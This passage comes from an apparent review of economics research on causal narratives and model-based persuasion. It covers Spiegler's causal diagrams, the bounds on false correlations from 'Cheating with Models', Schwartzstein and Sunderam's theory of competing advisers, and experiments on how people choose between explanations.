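The lever story's error disappears if the diagram also has a direct arrow from policy to regime change. The listener then has to look up how often the regime fell for each combination of policy and nationalism. Under a dovish policy, nationalism was always weak and the regime fell half the time. Under a hawkish policy, nationalism was weak half the time, and the regime fell in exactly those cases. The forecast is therefore 50% under either policy.

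This diagram is *fully connected*, meaning it has an arrow between every pair of variables. Spiegler points out in *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?* that the formula for such a diagram is just the chain rule, so it reproduces the data exactly. The mistakes come from the arrows a diagram leaves out.

People leave arrows out because a full diagram is a lot of work. With ten yes-or-no variables, the last one in a fully connected diagram has nine direct causes, and the listener needs its frequency for each of their 512 combinations. In a chain, the last variable has only one direct cause, so she needs two frequencies. Hardly anyone has the data or patience to estimate 512, and a short chain is much easier to remember and repeat.

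A diagram with no route from the action to the outcome gives the same forecast whatever the listener does, so it can't mislead her into thinking that the action matters. In the foreign-policy example, the policy in fact has no effect. If it did, a listener who relied on the diagram would miss it.

Spiegler's 2016 paper, as Ambuehl and colleagues report it, also gives a condition for diagrams between these extremes. It applies to someone who cares about only one outcome and chooses an action without first observing any of the other variables. She is certain to get the action's effect right, whatever the data, if her diagram has an arrow from the action to the outcome and no third variable pointing into either of them. It is also enough if another diagram that implies the same pattern of correlations meets this condition. The lever diagram fails because it has no direct arrow, and the opportunity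 diagram fails because nationalism also points into the outcome.

These guarantees are all about frequencies, so they tell the listener about causes only if nothing else was driving the action in the record. *False Narratives and Political Mobilization* (Eliaz, Galperti and Spiegler, 2022) gives an example where something else was driving it. A coalition of parties never taxes wealth, so inequality tends to rise when it governs. Its rivals say that keeping those parties out of power would reduce inequality. Their diagram has two variables and an arrow between them, so it is fully connected, and the correlation is real. But the rivals don't propose a wealth tax either, because it would be unpopular, so inequality will go on rising under them too. Their diagram leaves out tax policy, which caused the correlation.

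### Diagrams that are right on average

Many wrong diagrams still give the right overall forecast. Under the lever story, a government that continued to be hawkish half the time would expect the regime to fall in 50% of cases (half of 67% plus half of 33%). This matches how often the regime does fall, even though the story is wrong about each policy. Under the opportunity story, the same government would expect 56%, and a listener who kept track of how often hostile regimes fall could notice that this is too high.

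The difference comes from whether the diagram is *perfect*, meaning that whenever two variables are both direct causes of a third, an arrow also connects those two. Chains are perfect because no variable in them has more than one direct cause. The opportunity diagram isn't, because policy and nationalism are both direct causes of regime change in it and no arrow connects them. Spiegler proves that the listener's forecasts are right on average for every possible set of data if and only if her diagram is perfect.

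Spiegler's main application is monetary policy. The public thinks that inflation has two unrelated causes, the central bank's action and output (bank's action → inflation ← output). In his model, output rises when inflation is higher than the public expected, so it depends on the bank's action. When the public forecasts inflation after seeing that action, it weighs each level of output by its overall frequency instead of its frequency after that action. Spiegler finds a case in which the bank can exploit this error to keep inflation above the public's forecast on average, which raises output. A public that believed in a different diagram (bank's action → inflation → output) would also be wrong, but the bank couldn't surprise it on average.

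Imperfect diagrams don't always produce this bias. Spiegler shows that if the variables follow a joint normal distribution, in which every relationship is linear, the average forecasts are right under any diagram.

### How large a false correlation can be

A lay audience may reject an economic model that predicts wild swings in inflation when inflation has been steady, but few people will check whether the model gets the relationship between two variables right. Checking only that a model is right on average is therefore a weak safeguard. In *Cheating with Models*, Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss (2020) study how much an adviser can mislead such an audience. He must use real data and fit his diagram honestly, and the fitted diagram must give each variable, taken alone, its true distribution. Within those limits, he can choose any variables and any arrows.

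In their example, a drug company wants to show that a higher dose goes with better ten-year survival. It can't measure this yet, since ten years haven't passed. But it can measure how the dose affects a blood marker, and old records show how that marker correlates with survival. So it uses the chain dose → marker → survival. For normally distributed variables, the correlation that a chain implies between its two ends is the product of the correlations along it. If the correlation is 0.6 between dose and marker and 0.5 between marker and survival, the chain implies a correlation of 0.3 between dose and survival.

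Suppose that the drug does nothing and the true correlation between dose and survival is zero. The company can look for a marker that correlates with both, but because dose and survival are uncorrelated, the squares of the marker's correlations with them can't add up to more than 1. The best possible marker is an equal mixture of the two, with a correlation of 0.71 with each. The product of those correlations is 0.5, so with one well-chosen marker, the wrong diagram can forecast a correlation of 0.5 between dose and survival when the true correlation is zero.

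With n variables in total and a true correlation of r between the first and the last, the highest correlation the adviser can produce is

(cos(arccos(r) ÷ (n − 1)))ⁿ⁻¹

In geometric terms, a correlation is the cosine of an angle, so two uncorrelated variables are at right angles. Each variable the adviser adds between them splits that angle into more steps. Two equal steps give two cosines of 0.71, and three equal steps give three cosines of 0.87. With more steps, each cosine is closer to 1 and their product is larger.

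| Variables in the chain | Highest correlation when the true one is 0 | Highest correlation when the true one is −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 13 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The first added variable distorts the forecast most. With enough added variables, the adviser can bring the predicted correlation as close to 1 as he likes, even if the two things really move in opposite directions. He gains nothing by using a diagram more complicated than a chain, because a diagram that isn't perfect almost always gets the spread of some variable wrong, and Eliaz and colleagues prove that no perfect diagram does better than a chain of the same size or smaller.

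This is a worst case, and it needs a suitable variable to exist. A search of a World Health Organization database, which has hundreds of health and economic variables for every country, found an example. Urban population and deaths from liver cancer have a correlation of 0.05. A diagram that puts coal consumption between them predicts a correlation of 0.43, when the formula allows at most 0.53. The resulting story, that cities burn coal and coal causes cancer, sounds sensible, but anyone with the database can look up the 0.05 and see that it is wrong. The drug company's audience will have nothing to look up for ten years, so the trick is much more dangerous there.

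Letting a computer draw the diagram wouldn't help. Eliaz and colleagues consider an analyst who chooses only the variables and leaves the arrows to a standard procedure that allows each variable at most one direct cause. Given the worst-case variables, the procedure still produces the misleading chain. So asking an adviser how many variables he tried matters more than asking how he arrived at his arrows.

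Burkovskaya and Starkov assume that a listener insists on a diagram that matches every correlation in the data. Such a listener would reject all of these chains if she had the figures for the variables at both ends.

The limits are lower for some other kinds of data. If every variable is yes-or-no and each answer is equally common, a chain of three variables can turn a true correlation of zero into at most 0.25, and even a very long chain can't exceed 0.37. These limits don't apply to the foreign-policy example, because nationalism is strong only a quarter of the time. The forecasts of 67% and 33% in that example imply a correlation of 0.33 between dovish policy and regime change, when the true correlation is zero.

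## Finding which explanation a listener will adopt

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's limit on persuasion applies to a listener who adopts whichever explanation best fits the known data. A listener who chooses differently can be persuaded of different explanations, so anyone using the limit needs to know how people choose. Three recent sets of experiments give a partial answer.

### The candidate rules

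Two bags, A and B, hold six balls each. One of two robots filled them, and each robot was equally likely to have done it:

| | Purple balls in bag A | Purple balls in bag B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Robot 2 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The other balls are orange. A computer picks a bag at random and draws one ball from it. The listener sees the ball and must say how likely it is to have come from bag A. Each robot's way of filling the bags is a model in the sense used so far. Aina and Schneider (2026), in *Weighting Competing Models*, gave this problem and others like it to more than a thousand people.

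Suppose the ball is purple. If Robot 1 filled the bags, one of the four purple balls is in A, so the chance that the ball came from A is 25%. If Robot 2 filled them, five of the six purple balls are in A, so the chance is 83%. Robot 2's model fits a purple ball better, because half of its twelve balls are purple, compared with a third of Robot 1's. If the ball is orange, Robot 1's model fits better (2/3 against 1/2), and the chance of A is 63% under Robot 1 and 17% under Robot 2.

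Under *best fit*, the listener keeps the better-fitting model and forgets the other. She believes Robot 2 after a purple ball and Robot 1 after an orange one.

*Bayesian averaging.* She keeps both models and weights each by its fit. After a purple ball the weights are 60% for Robot 2 and 40% for Robot 1, and her belief in A is 0.6 × 83% + 0.4 × 25%, or 60%. This is the correct answer, since six of the ten purple balls are in an A bag.

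Under *equal averaging*, the listener uses the ball to learn about the bags but not about the robots, so she gives each model half the weight whatever the ball's colour.

Two other rules apply only when something is at stake. Suppose a bet on A pays £60 if the bag is A and £40 if it is B, while a bet on B pays £100 if the bag is B and nothing otherwise.

Under the *most attractive promise* rule, the listener adopts the model that would make her best off if it were true. After a purple ball, a believer in Robot 1 would bet on B and expect £75, while a believer in Robot 2 would bet on A and expect £57, so the hopeful listener believes in Robot 1.

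Under the *best worst case* rule, she asks what each bet would earn if the other model were true. She bets on A because that bet would still earn £45 on average if Robot 1 had filled the bags, while a bet on B would earn only £17 if Robot 2 had.

| Rule | Belief in A after purple | Belief in A after orange | Bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 83% | 63% | A both times |
| Bayesian averaging | 60% | 43% | A after purple, B after orange |
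| Equal averaging | 54% | 40% | A after purple, B after orange |
| Most attractive promise | 25% | 17% | B both times |
| Best worst case | not needed | not needed | A both times |

The listener who goes by fit bets on A and the hopeful listener bets on B, whatever the colour of the ball. Best fit and caution lead to the same bets here only because A is the safe bet. If A were the gamble and B the safe bet, the listener who goes by fit and the hopeful listener would both bet on A, and the cautious listener would bet on B. A single choice therefore seldom shows which rule someone used, so experimenters have to vary the stakes and the data.

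Some listeners may prefer simple explanations, and others complicated ones. The two robots' models are equally simple, but the explanations of the entrepreneur's record differ in complexity. A listener who prefers simplicity keeps the single success rate and forecasts 57%, while one who prefers complexity accepts that something changed and forecasts 80%.

A listener might also check an explanation against a single case she remembers. With one ball, this is the same as judging it by fit. With a longer record, the check can be useless. Under both explanations of the entrepreneur's record, any one company considered alone had a 50% chance of failing, so checking one company doesn't help her choose between them, even though the story of a change fits the whole record five times better.

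### How much weight people give each explanation

Aina and Schneider ran their main study online in April 2024 with 300 Americans, who each made seven guesses about five different pairs of robots. The screen showed what each robot's model implied about the bag, so participants didn't have to apply Bayes' rule and only had to decide how much to trust each robot.

That makes it possible to work out the weights from the guesses:

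weight on the better-fitting model = (guess − worse-fitting model's forecast) ÷ (better-fitting model's forecast − worse-fitting model's forecast)

After a purple ball, the two forecasts are 25% and 83%. Someone who says 83% has put all the weight on Robot 2, while someone who says 60% has moved 35 of the 58 points from 25% to 83%, which is a weight of about 60% on Robot 2.

Participants most often relied entirely on the better-fitting model, with 33% of guesses falling within two points of its forecast. Another 18% of guesses matched an equal average of the models, 12% matched the worse-fitting model alone, and only 8% matched the correct Bayesian answer. Of the participants, 36% relied on a single model in at least six of their seven guesses.

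People who choose the worse-fitting model seem to do so mostly by mistake. Among participants who saw the same robots and the same colour of ball twice and used a single model each time, 16% picked a different model the second time. None of the 90 participants who used a single model in all seven tasks chose the worse-fitting one every time. Aina and Schneider also tested whether people favour the model that gives the most definite answer, and found that definiteness predicted almost nothing once they allowed for fit.

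The average guess was only five points from the correct answer because guesses that were too high offset guesses that were too low. The average alone would therefore make the participants seem more accurate than they were.

Choosing explanations by fit can also make a person more certain whatever the evidence. Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the bag is A, and adopts whichever explanation fits best. After a purple ball, she believes in Robot 2 and thinks A is 83% likely. After an orange ball, she believes in Robot 1 and thinks A is 63% likely. Both colours therefore make her think A is more likely than she did at the start. Averaged over the balls she might have seen, her belief is 71%, whereas a Bayesian's average would be 50%, as in the prosecutor's case. Aina and Schneider give the example of a politician who convinces voters that elections are fair if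 she wins and rigged if she loses.

Aina and Schneider had 300 cases in which one person saw both colours for the same pair of robots. In half of them, the person's two beliefs lay on the same side of 50%, usually the side predicted if people adopt the better-fitting model. Careless guessing could produce some of this, so they later ran a version in which the two robots' models agreed about which bag the ball was evidence for. Beliefs then moved the same way for both colours in 9% of cases, against 55% when the models disagreed.

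The main pattern was much the same whether or not participants knew that the robots were equally likely, and whether or not they had to press a key repeatedly to see each forecast. When a third robot offered a model whose forecast was the correct Bayesian answer, few participants adopted it, and the best-fitting model was still the most popular. The third model's fit was an average of the other two, so it could never be the highest. An adviser who honestly blends two extreme explanations is therefore at a disadvantage with a listener who chooses by fit.

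People who did well on a short test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were less likely to rely on a single model. Consistent Bayesians, who used both models correctly, had a median response time more than three times that of people who picked one model.

### Rejecting explanations that the data contradict

Either robot could have produced either colour, so nobody could rule one out. Listeners often have records that could rule out an explanation. In *Choice with Competing Models*, Ambuehl and Thysen (2025) tested how well 414 participants in a Zurich laboratory used such records.

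In each round, a participant chose how much to invest by following one of two advisers on a screen. Each adviser had a causal diagram connecting the investment, the bonus it would produce and two coloured counters. A computer had fitted each diagram to accurate data. Each adviser promised a payoff and named the investment that would be best if their diagram were right. In 14 rounds, one of the two diagrams was right.

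Participants could open up to 18 charts, each showing how two of the variables moved together, either overall or with a third held fixed. Nobody explained how a chart could refute a diagram, for example that the chain investment → red counter → bonus is wrong if the chart holding the red counter fixed still shows a relationship between investment and bonus.

Most participants worked this out for themselves. From participants' choices over the 14 rounds, Ambuehl and Thysen estimate that about three in five could spot every kind of contradiction. About a quarter could spot only some kinds, such as an arrow between two variables that the charts showed to be unrelated. The remaining sixth made no consistent use of the charts. Careless choices were common in every group, and even the best group followed the wrong adviser about one time in ten. The average participant chose correctly in 10 of the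 14 rounds, compared with the 7 expected from guessing.

Participants also chose sensible charts to check. The median participant opened four charts per round, and most of the opened charts that held a third variable fixed were ones for which the two diagrams made different predictions.

Participants looked for contradictions and paid little attention to size. One chart plotted the bonus against the investment, so participants could have read off a rough answer without thinking about the diagrams, but they opened it in only 26% of cases. In four extra rounds both diagrams were wrong, and in three of those one diagram contradicted the data less often than the other. Between 57% and 69% of participants followed the adviser whose diagram had fewer contradictions. Doing so can lead to a worse investment. In one of these rounds the best investment was 78, and the diagram with fewer contradictions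 implied 8 while the other implied 36.

In this experiment, the two diagrams in a round always had the same shape with the counters swapped, so participants could not choose between them by simplicity. They could in an earlier version, which had a different design and different participants. About 23% of participants in that version favoured the more complex diagrams in some rounds, and 9% favoured the simpler ones. Ambuehl and Thysen suggest that people may think a diagram with more arrows can fit anything.

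### Caution, and a misreading that looks like hope

Eliaz and Spiegler assume that people are drawn to the story with the most attractive promise. Among Ambuehl and Thysen's participants who had charts to consult, only about 4% followed the higher promise when they couldn't tell which diagram was right, while 18% chose cautiously and roughly as many chose at random. The cautious participants either followed the adviser whose advice would do least harm if it were wrong or chose the smaller investment.

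Most participants had rejected the wrong diagram, so their choices didn't show what they would do without evidence. In a second part of the experiment, Ambuehl and Thysen took away the diagrams and charts and said only that one of the two advisers was right. The payoffs, in Swiss francs, were close to these:

| | If this adviser is right | If the other adviser is right |
|---|---|---|
| Follow adviser 1 | 72 | 18 |
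| Follow adviser 2 | 48 | 42 |

A hopeful person follows adviser 1 and a cautious person follows adviser 2. When participants saw the payoffs laid out like this, fewer than 10% followed adviser 1.

Real advisers don't present their advice this way. Each can only make forecasts from his own explanation. Adviser 1 would say you will get 72 by following him and 42 by following his rival. Adviser 2 would say you will get 48 by following him and 18 by following his rival. When participants saw the numbers in this form, about a third followed adviser 1.

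These people may have been hopeful, or they may have misread the numbers. Someone might take 72 and 42 as the good and bad results of following adviser 1, and 48 and 18 as the good and bad results of following adviser 2. That person will think both results are better with adviser 1. In fact, 42 is what adviser 2's advice earns if adviser 1 is right.

Ambuehl and Thysen separated hope from misreading by changing the payoffs so that both results really were better with adviser 1. Following him earned 72 if he was right and 42 if he was wrong, against 48 and 18 for adviser 2. With the plain layout, almost everyone followed adviser 1. When each adviser gave his own forecasts, about a quarter of choices went to adviser 2. Hope can't explain those choices, since adviser 2 also promised less, and Ambuehl and Thysen attributed them to misreading. So most of the apparently hopeful choices were probably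 errors too, and people with higher scores on the reasoning test made fewer of them.

For a real listener, it may not matter much whether she is hopeful or confused, because advisers normally speak in the form that causes the confusion. To learn what she could lose by following an adviser, she has to ask his rival, because the adviser's own explanation is based on the assumption that he is right.

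Half of the participants played for triple stakes, worth up to about $90 in some cases. They were no better at rejecting wrong diagrams. The estimated share who could spot every contradiction was 57% with high stakes and 65% with low ones. In the second part, they followed the higher promise slightly less often. The clearest effect was in rounds where both diagrams were wrong, where higher stakes lowered the share who followed the adviser with fewer contradictions from 61% to 45% and raised the share who chose by the better worst case from 9% to 22%.

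Ambuehl and Thysen conclude that people's failures to find the right diagram mostly reflect limited ability, since higher stakes would have helped if the problem were lack of effort. That seems right for people who had agreed to spend over an hour in a laboratory, but it is less convincing for others. In pilot studies on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, more than 80% of participants never opened a single chart.

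### Stories told beside the data

The experiments in *Causal Narratives* tested whether a story could mislead people who had all the data in front of them. In the main one, participants saw a table of 16 rows with three variables, which had neutral labels so that nobody would bring in outside beliefs:

| Choice | Z | Y | Number of rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | triangle | on | 4 |
| Blue | circle | off | 4 |
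| Green | circle | on | 4 |
| Green | circle | off | 4 |

This is the same pattern as in the foreign-policy example, with the triangle in place of strong nationalism. Participants decided how often to choose blue. They earned a dollar when Y was on and paid a cost that grew as they moved away from 50%. Y was on half the time for either colour, so the best choice was 50%. Choosing only one colour would have lost them a third of their expected earnings.

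They then heard a story as advice. In the chain story, Z is a triangle only after blue and Y is always on when Z is a triangle, so they should choose blue more often. In the common-effect story, Z is an outside circumstance and Y is always off when blue is combined with a circle, so they should choose green more often to guard against that combination. The observations in both stories are true of the table. A listener who applied Spiegler's procedure exactly would choose blue 75% of the time after the chain story, and between 22% and 41% of the time after the common-effect story.

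Among 1,527 online participants, the average frequency of blue was 18 percentage points higher after the chain story than after the common-effect story. The procedure predicts a gap of 34 to 53 points, so the stories moved people in the predicted directions but only about a third to a half as far. A group of 103 students at the London School of Economics gave similar results.

Before they heard a story, half of the online participants leaned towards blue, a quarter leaned towards green, and a quarter were near 50%. A story had little effect on people who already leaned its way, but it moved those who leaned against it by 21 points. Participants who started near 50% moved 10 points towards blue after the chain story and 8 points towards green after the common-effect story, so the two stories were about equally persuasive. The chain story ended up with more followers because more people had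 already thought of something like it. When the experimenters asked 201 other people to write advice about this table, 14.5% wrote the chain story and 2% wrote the common-effect story.

The chain story influenced choices even when it was harmful. In another table, Y was on twice as often after green as after blue, and the best strategy was to choose blue 25% of the time. After the chain story, participants chose blue well over 25% of the time on average, and many chose it more than half the time.

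Some participants may have been doing as they were told. To check, the experimenters presented the chain story with a table that didn't contain its pattern. In this test, 47% of the online participants and 27% of the students moved at least slightly toward the story. The test is very strict, but it suggests that many people weren't comparing the story with the data. Excluding those who moved toward the story made little difference to the main results.

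When participants heard the chain and common-effect stories together, their average choice fell between the averages for each story alone. The result was similar when the chain story was paired with a plain summary of how often Y was on for each colour, with advice to choose 50%. The chain story still pulled the average above 50%, although this was less clear among the more attentive participants. When one group was asked how likely each of the two stories was to be true, 92% of the answers gave both some chance of being true.

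The experimenters found the same willingness to credit both stories on real subjects, such as gun laws, antibiotics and taxes. The 200 Democrats and Republicans gave some weight to each of two opposed stories in 94% of their answers. But they were asked how often each story holds, so someone who thinks that antibiotics help some patients and breed dangerous bacteria in others would give weight to both without being undecided.

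### Which rule to expect

The results seem to conflict. Nearly half of the guesses about the robots matched a single model, while almost everyone in *Causal Narratives* gave credit to two stories at once. Part of the difference probably comes from the questions. If you ask people to rate two stories separately, few will give either of them exactly 0% or 100%. Aina and Schneider inferred the weights from a guess about something else, and each robot's forecast was marked on the scale, which made it easy to adopt one of them outright. Neither study shows that everyone uses the same rule, and what people do depends a good deal on what they have to go on:

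| The listener's situation | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|
| A little data, and explanations that each come with a clear forecast | Best fit is the most common rule, but many people average, usually badly |
| Plenty of data, and a willingness to look | Most people reject explanations that the data contradict |
| No way to test the explanations, and the downside in plain view | Most people choose cautiously |
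| No way to test them, and only each adviser's own forecasts | Most are still cautious, but up to a third follow the higher promise |
| Opposed stories, and freedom to choose something in between | People compromise |

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's limit is therefore best read as a warning about what could happen to any one listener, since a crowd's average will usually move less. A theory of politics built on hopeful voters depends on people who can't or don't check the stories, and who don't see what happens if their favourite story is wrong.

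These experiments left out motives and prior knowledge, which both matter outside the laboratory. The robots had no motives, and the participants had no reason to want the bag to be A. Aina and Schneider left out motives deliberately, to isolate how people weigh models, so their results can't show whether people discount an explanation from someone with something to sell. The neutral colours and symbols also kept participants from using prior knowledge, which is the listener's main protection in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory. Someone who hears an explanation about her own health or town knows more about the subject than the participants knew about the symbols.

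Ambuehl and Thysen's participants had an easier task than many real listeners. Their charts showed the true relationships without sampling error, so an adviser couldn't exploit chance patterns in a small sample. The experiment also left out pairs of diagrams that no one could distinguish using charts, such as a chain and a common cause.

Each experiment also took a single sitting, and Aina and Schneider's participants saw only one ball before each guess, so these studies don't show whether people keep the first explanation they adopt as more evidence arrives. Session length and payment size may be less serious problems. Ambuehl and colleagues report that psychology experiments lasting days or weeks often reach the same broad conclusions as short ones, and that errors of judgment mostly persist when the stakes are many times larger.

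## Adding a rival adviser when the best-fitting explanation wins

A listener who chooses the explanation that best fits the data can hear from several advisers and still end up with a false belief. A rival adviser protects her only if his explanation fits better than the others, and the true explanation often doesn't fit best.

### A rival who tells the truth

Schwartzstein and Sunderam model a truthful rival by making the truth the listener's default explanation, so the limit on persuasion depends on how well the truth fits the known data.

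The entrepreneur's investor's default model was already the true one, so a truthful rival gives her no extra protection. The true model's fit is still only 1/60, and an adviser who can offer any model can raise her forecast from 57% to 99%, as before.

The true explanation fits the known record badly here because it allows for chance. If success is partly luck, many different records were possible, and it must assign each some probability. An adviser who already knows which record occurred can offer an explanation that assigns no probability to the others.

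In a simpler case from the same paper, the entrepreneur has had only one company, and it succeeded. The true model has a fit of 1/2 and gives a forecast of 67% for the next company. The adviser says that founders with a success rate above 50% always succeed the first time, and that those below 50% always fail the first time. Half of all founders have a rate above 50%, so this explanation also has a fit of 1/2, but its forecast is 75%. The adviser gains only eight points because one success isn't surprising. He can move the forecast much further when the record is two failures followed by three successes, because that record is much less likely.

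Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest that Jim Collins's management book *Good to Great* may owe some of its appeal to explanations fitted after the event. Collins, who wrote that he started with no theory to test, picked 11 firms with fifteen years of exceptional share performance and then looked for what set them apart. Factors chosen this way are likely to fit the firms' records better than an account in which some of the firms were lucky. The same problem may explain why some investors ignore unbiased advice that would have improved their returns, since their honest adviser was trying to be correct and was competing with a biased one who was trying to convince them.

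### Two advisers who want opposite things

Suppose one adviser wants the investor's forecast to be high, another wants it to be low, and she will consider any model. The advisers take turns, and each new explanation has to fit the record better than the other adviser's last one. Each adviser claims that founders whose success rates fall in some range always produce exactly this record and that other founders never do. Because the investor's prior treats all success rates as equally likely, the fit of such a claim is the share of all possible success rates that its range covers.

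| Adviser | Founders who would have this record | Fit | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants it high | The top sixtieth | 1.7% | 99% |
| Wants it low | The bottom 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Wants it high | The top 30% | 30% | 85% |
| Wants it low | The bottom 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Wants it high | The top 90% | 90% | 55% |
| Wants it low | All of them | 100% | 50% |

According to the last explanation, any founder would have had this record, so the record is no evidence about this founder. No other explanation can fit the record better. Any explanation that changes the investor's belief has a movement above 1, so its fit is below 100%.

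The theory doesn't actually involve taking turns. Schwartzstein and Sunderam look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which no adviser can do better by changing his explanation while the others keep theirs. They show that the listener can hold a given belief in equilibrium if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

1. Some model that induces the belief fits the data at least as well as her default explanation.
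2. Any belief that one of the advisers would like better requires at least as much movement.

If the second condition failed, an adviser could offer a better-fitting explanation that led to a belief he preferred, and the listener would adopt it. When one adviser wants the forecast as high as possible and the other wants it as low as possible, the only belief that meets both conditions is the prior. The investor ends up at 50%, her forecast before she saw the record, though she would have reached the correct 57% by reading it on her own.

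Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest that this may be why beliefs about subjects such as climate change are so stubborn, even though short conversations can change people's political views. A single persuader sways people, but persuaders with opposite aims cancel each other out. The two also see this pattern in financial news. The *Wall Street Journal* columnist Vermont Royster remarked in 1986 that whatever the market did, somebody would have an explanation ready. Explanations that can be found for any outcome afterwards are of little use for prediction.

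### Less movement can mean more error

In the example above, competition leaves the investor seven points from the truth, compared with 42 points with one unrestricted adviser. But competition limits how far a belief moves from the prior, and the prior may be further from the truth than the belief that one biased adviser would have led to.

This happens to Pat if his 75-and-25 rule is true. After the fund's high year, the correct probability that the fund is good is 43%. The broker alone can raise Pat's belief to 57%, which is 14 points too high. If a rival who wants Pat to think as badly of the fund as possible also advises him, Pat goes back to his prior of 20%, which is 23 points too low. He still makes the right decision, since he should invest only at 50% or more. But if his prior were 30%, the correct probability would be 56% and he should invest. With only the broker advising him,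 he would invest, though he would overestimate the fund. With both advisers, he would stay at 30% and miss a good investment.

When the choice is yes or no, the adviser whose preferred choice the listener already leans towards has the advantage. At a prior of 20%, Pat leans against the fund, so the rival only has to say that a high year was bound to happen. The broker needs to raise Pat's belief to 50%, and no explanation that does so has a fit above 40%. If Pat's prior were 60%, the broker could win by saying that the high year meant nothing. Last year's return doesn't affect who wins in either case.

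A second adviser with the same aim as the first offers little protection. If two advisers both want the investor's forecast to be high, a forecast of 99% is an equilibrium. A forecast equal to her prior is also an equilibrium, because neither adviser acting alone can beat a rival who says that the record was inevitable. But advisers who both want the deal to happen have no reason to say that. So a second opinion is more useful when it comes from someone who would gain from a different decision.

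Adding more advisers doesn't fix the waste of data either. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that once the prior is the only equilibrium, it remains the only one no matter how many advisers join, even if they are honest. But a correct belief that is an equilibrium may stop being one when another adviser joins.

### An honest adviser may do better with a false model

An honest adviser who faces a single biased rival can compete if he wants Pat to reach the correct 43% but doesn't insist on the true model. He can tell Pat that all good funds and a third of bad ones have a high year. A high year is still three times as likely for a good fund as for a bad one, so Pat's posterior is still 43%. But the fit rises from 35% to 47%, because Pat would now expect 20 good funds and about 27 bad ones out of a hundred to have a high year.

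The broker could get Pat to 57% against the truth, but to at most 20 ÷ 47, or 43%, against the false model. He therefore can't push Pat beyond the correct belief when he faces the false model.

The general method is to multiply every probability in the true model by the same number until the largest reaches 100%. This keeps the conclusion the same and gives the best fit possible for that conclusion. For the entrepreneur, this means claiming that a founder with a 60% success rate was certain to have this record. This model fits 29 times better than the truth, and a rival who wants a high forecast can then raise it to only 76% instead of 99%.

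Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that people who insist on telling accurate stories are at a serious disadvantage. Their example is a climate scientist who feels obliged to say that some short-term variation in temperature is probably just noise. This result is about persuasion and doesn't recommend telling inaccurate stories. To win, the honest adviser has to claim that good funds always have high years. Pat could refute that by finding one good fund with a poor year, and he might then stop trusting the adviser. The calculation covers one decision based on one set of data, so it leaves out what happens if the adviser is caught.

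### What the result depends on

*Everyone has the same data.* Schwartzstein and Sunderam contrast their result with earlier research on advisers who compete by revealing evidence, where competition often pushes listeners towards the truth. If a prosecutor leaves out an alibi, the defence lawyer has every reason to tell the jury about it. When both sides can only reinterpret facts that everyone has seen, a rival has no such evidence to add. Real disputes usually involve both new evidence and reinterpretation. A rival who brings figures on how often bad funds have high years would help Pat far more than one who brings another explanation.

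*The listener is open to any model.* If the investor will accept only stories in which something changed, the best-fitting one still counts the last three companies and gives a forecast of 80%. An adviser who wants a low forecast can't beat it, so adding him has no effect.

Suppose instead that she would also believe that the first two companies showed the founder's real ability, while the other three came from a lucky spell with its own success rate. This explanation has the same fit, 1/12, but its forecast is 25%. The two explanations lead to opposite decisions, and she can't choose between them by fit.

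Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe another case in which the set of models is limited and competition moves the listener only part of the way back to her prior. They also note that people may be open to many readings of some facts but only one reading of others. An investor might accept any story about a share's recent price swings but read its latest earnings in only one way. With opposed advisers, the price swings would no longer affect her beliefs, but the earnings still would. If the earnings were bad news and the price swings were good news, she would end up too pessimistic.

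*The listener keeps one explanation.* Someone who averaged the explanations, weighting each by its fit, would still use some of the evidence. Suppose Pat averages his own explanation (a fit of 35% and a posterior of 43%), the broker's (35% and 57%) and the rival's claim that a high year was inevitable (100% and 20%). The weighted average is 32%, which is closer to the truth than the 20% he would reach from the rival's claim alone. In Aina and Schneider's experiment with the robots, about a third of guesses relied on the better-fitting model alone, so losing all of the evidence is probably an extreme case.

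### Advisers and investors in an experiment

Barron and Fries had people play an investment game to test Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory. The game paired each adviser with an investor, and both saw whether an invented company had succeeded or failed in each of ten years. They knew that the company had changed its chief executive once, between the end of year 2 and the end of year 8. Each chief executive had a fixed chance of success per year, and every value from 0% to 100% was equally likely.

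The investor had to estimate the current chief executive's chance of success, and a more accurate estimate raised the investor's chance of a £3.75 bonus. A third of the advisers had the same incentive as the investor. Another third earned more when the investor's estimate was high, and the rest earned more when it was low. Investors knew these proportions but not which kind of adviser they had.

The adviser sent three numbers: the old chief executive's chance of success, the year of the change and the new chief executive's chance of success. Only the last affected anyone's pay, and the other two were there to make it believable.

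In March 2022, 360 people played a version in which advisers knew the true numbers. In June 2023, a different 360 people played a version in which advisers had only the same ten-year record as the investors, and the investors knew this. Everyone played ten rounds on Prolific and got no feedback until the end.

Take one of Barron and Fries's example records: failure, success, success, failure, then four successes, a failure and a success. Since each story gives exact numbers, its fit is the probability of the record at those numbers, without any averaging. Barron and Fries divide this by the fit of the best possible story for the record. The index runs from 0 for the worst story to 1 for the best. For this record, it works out as follows:

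| Story | Old chief executive | Change after | New chief executive | Fit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 50% | Year 4 | 83% | 1 |
| Ambitious, high | 50% | Year 4 | 90% | 0.88 |
| Low | 75% | Year 8 | 50% | 0.66 |
| Very low | 75% | Year 8 | 20% | 0.43 |

An adviser who wants a low estimate does best by moving the change to year 8. The new chief executive then has one failure and one success, and the old one gets credit for the good years.

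The advisers behaved much like this. On average, those who wanted a high estimate gave a higher figure for the new chief executive and a lower figure for the old one than those who wanted a low estimate. This held in all ten rounds. They seem to have understood that an exaggerated claim needs a supporting story that fits the record.

Investors whose adviser wanted a high estimate gave higher estimates than those whose adviser wanted a low one, even when they knew the adviser had no more information than they did. An investor who reasoned strategically would have ignored such an adviser. The effect was fairly modest, though. In a registration for a later study, Barron and Fries put it at 4.8 percentage points in this version.

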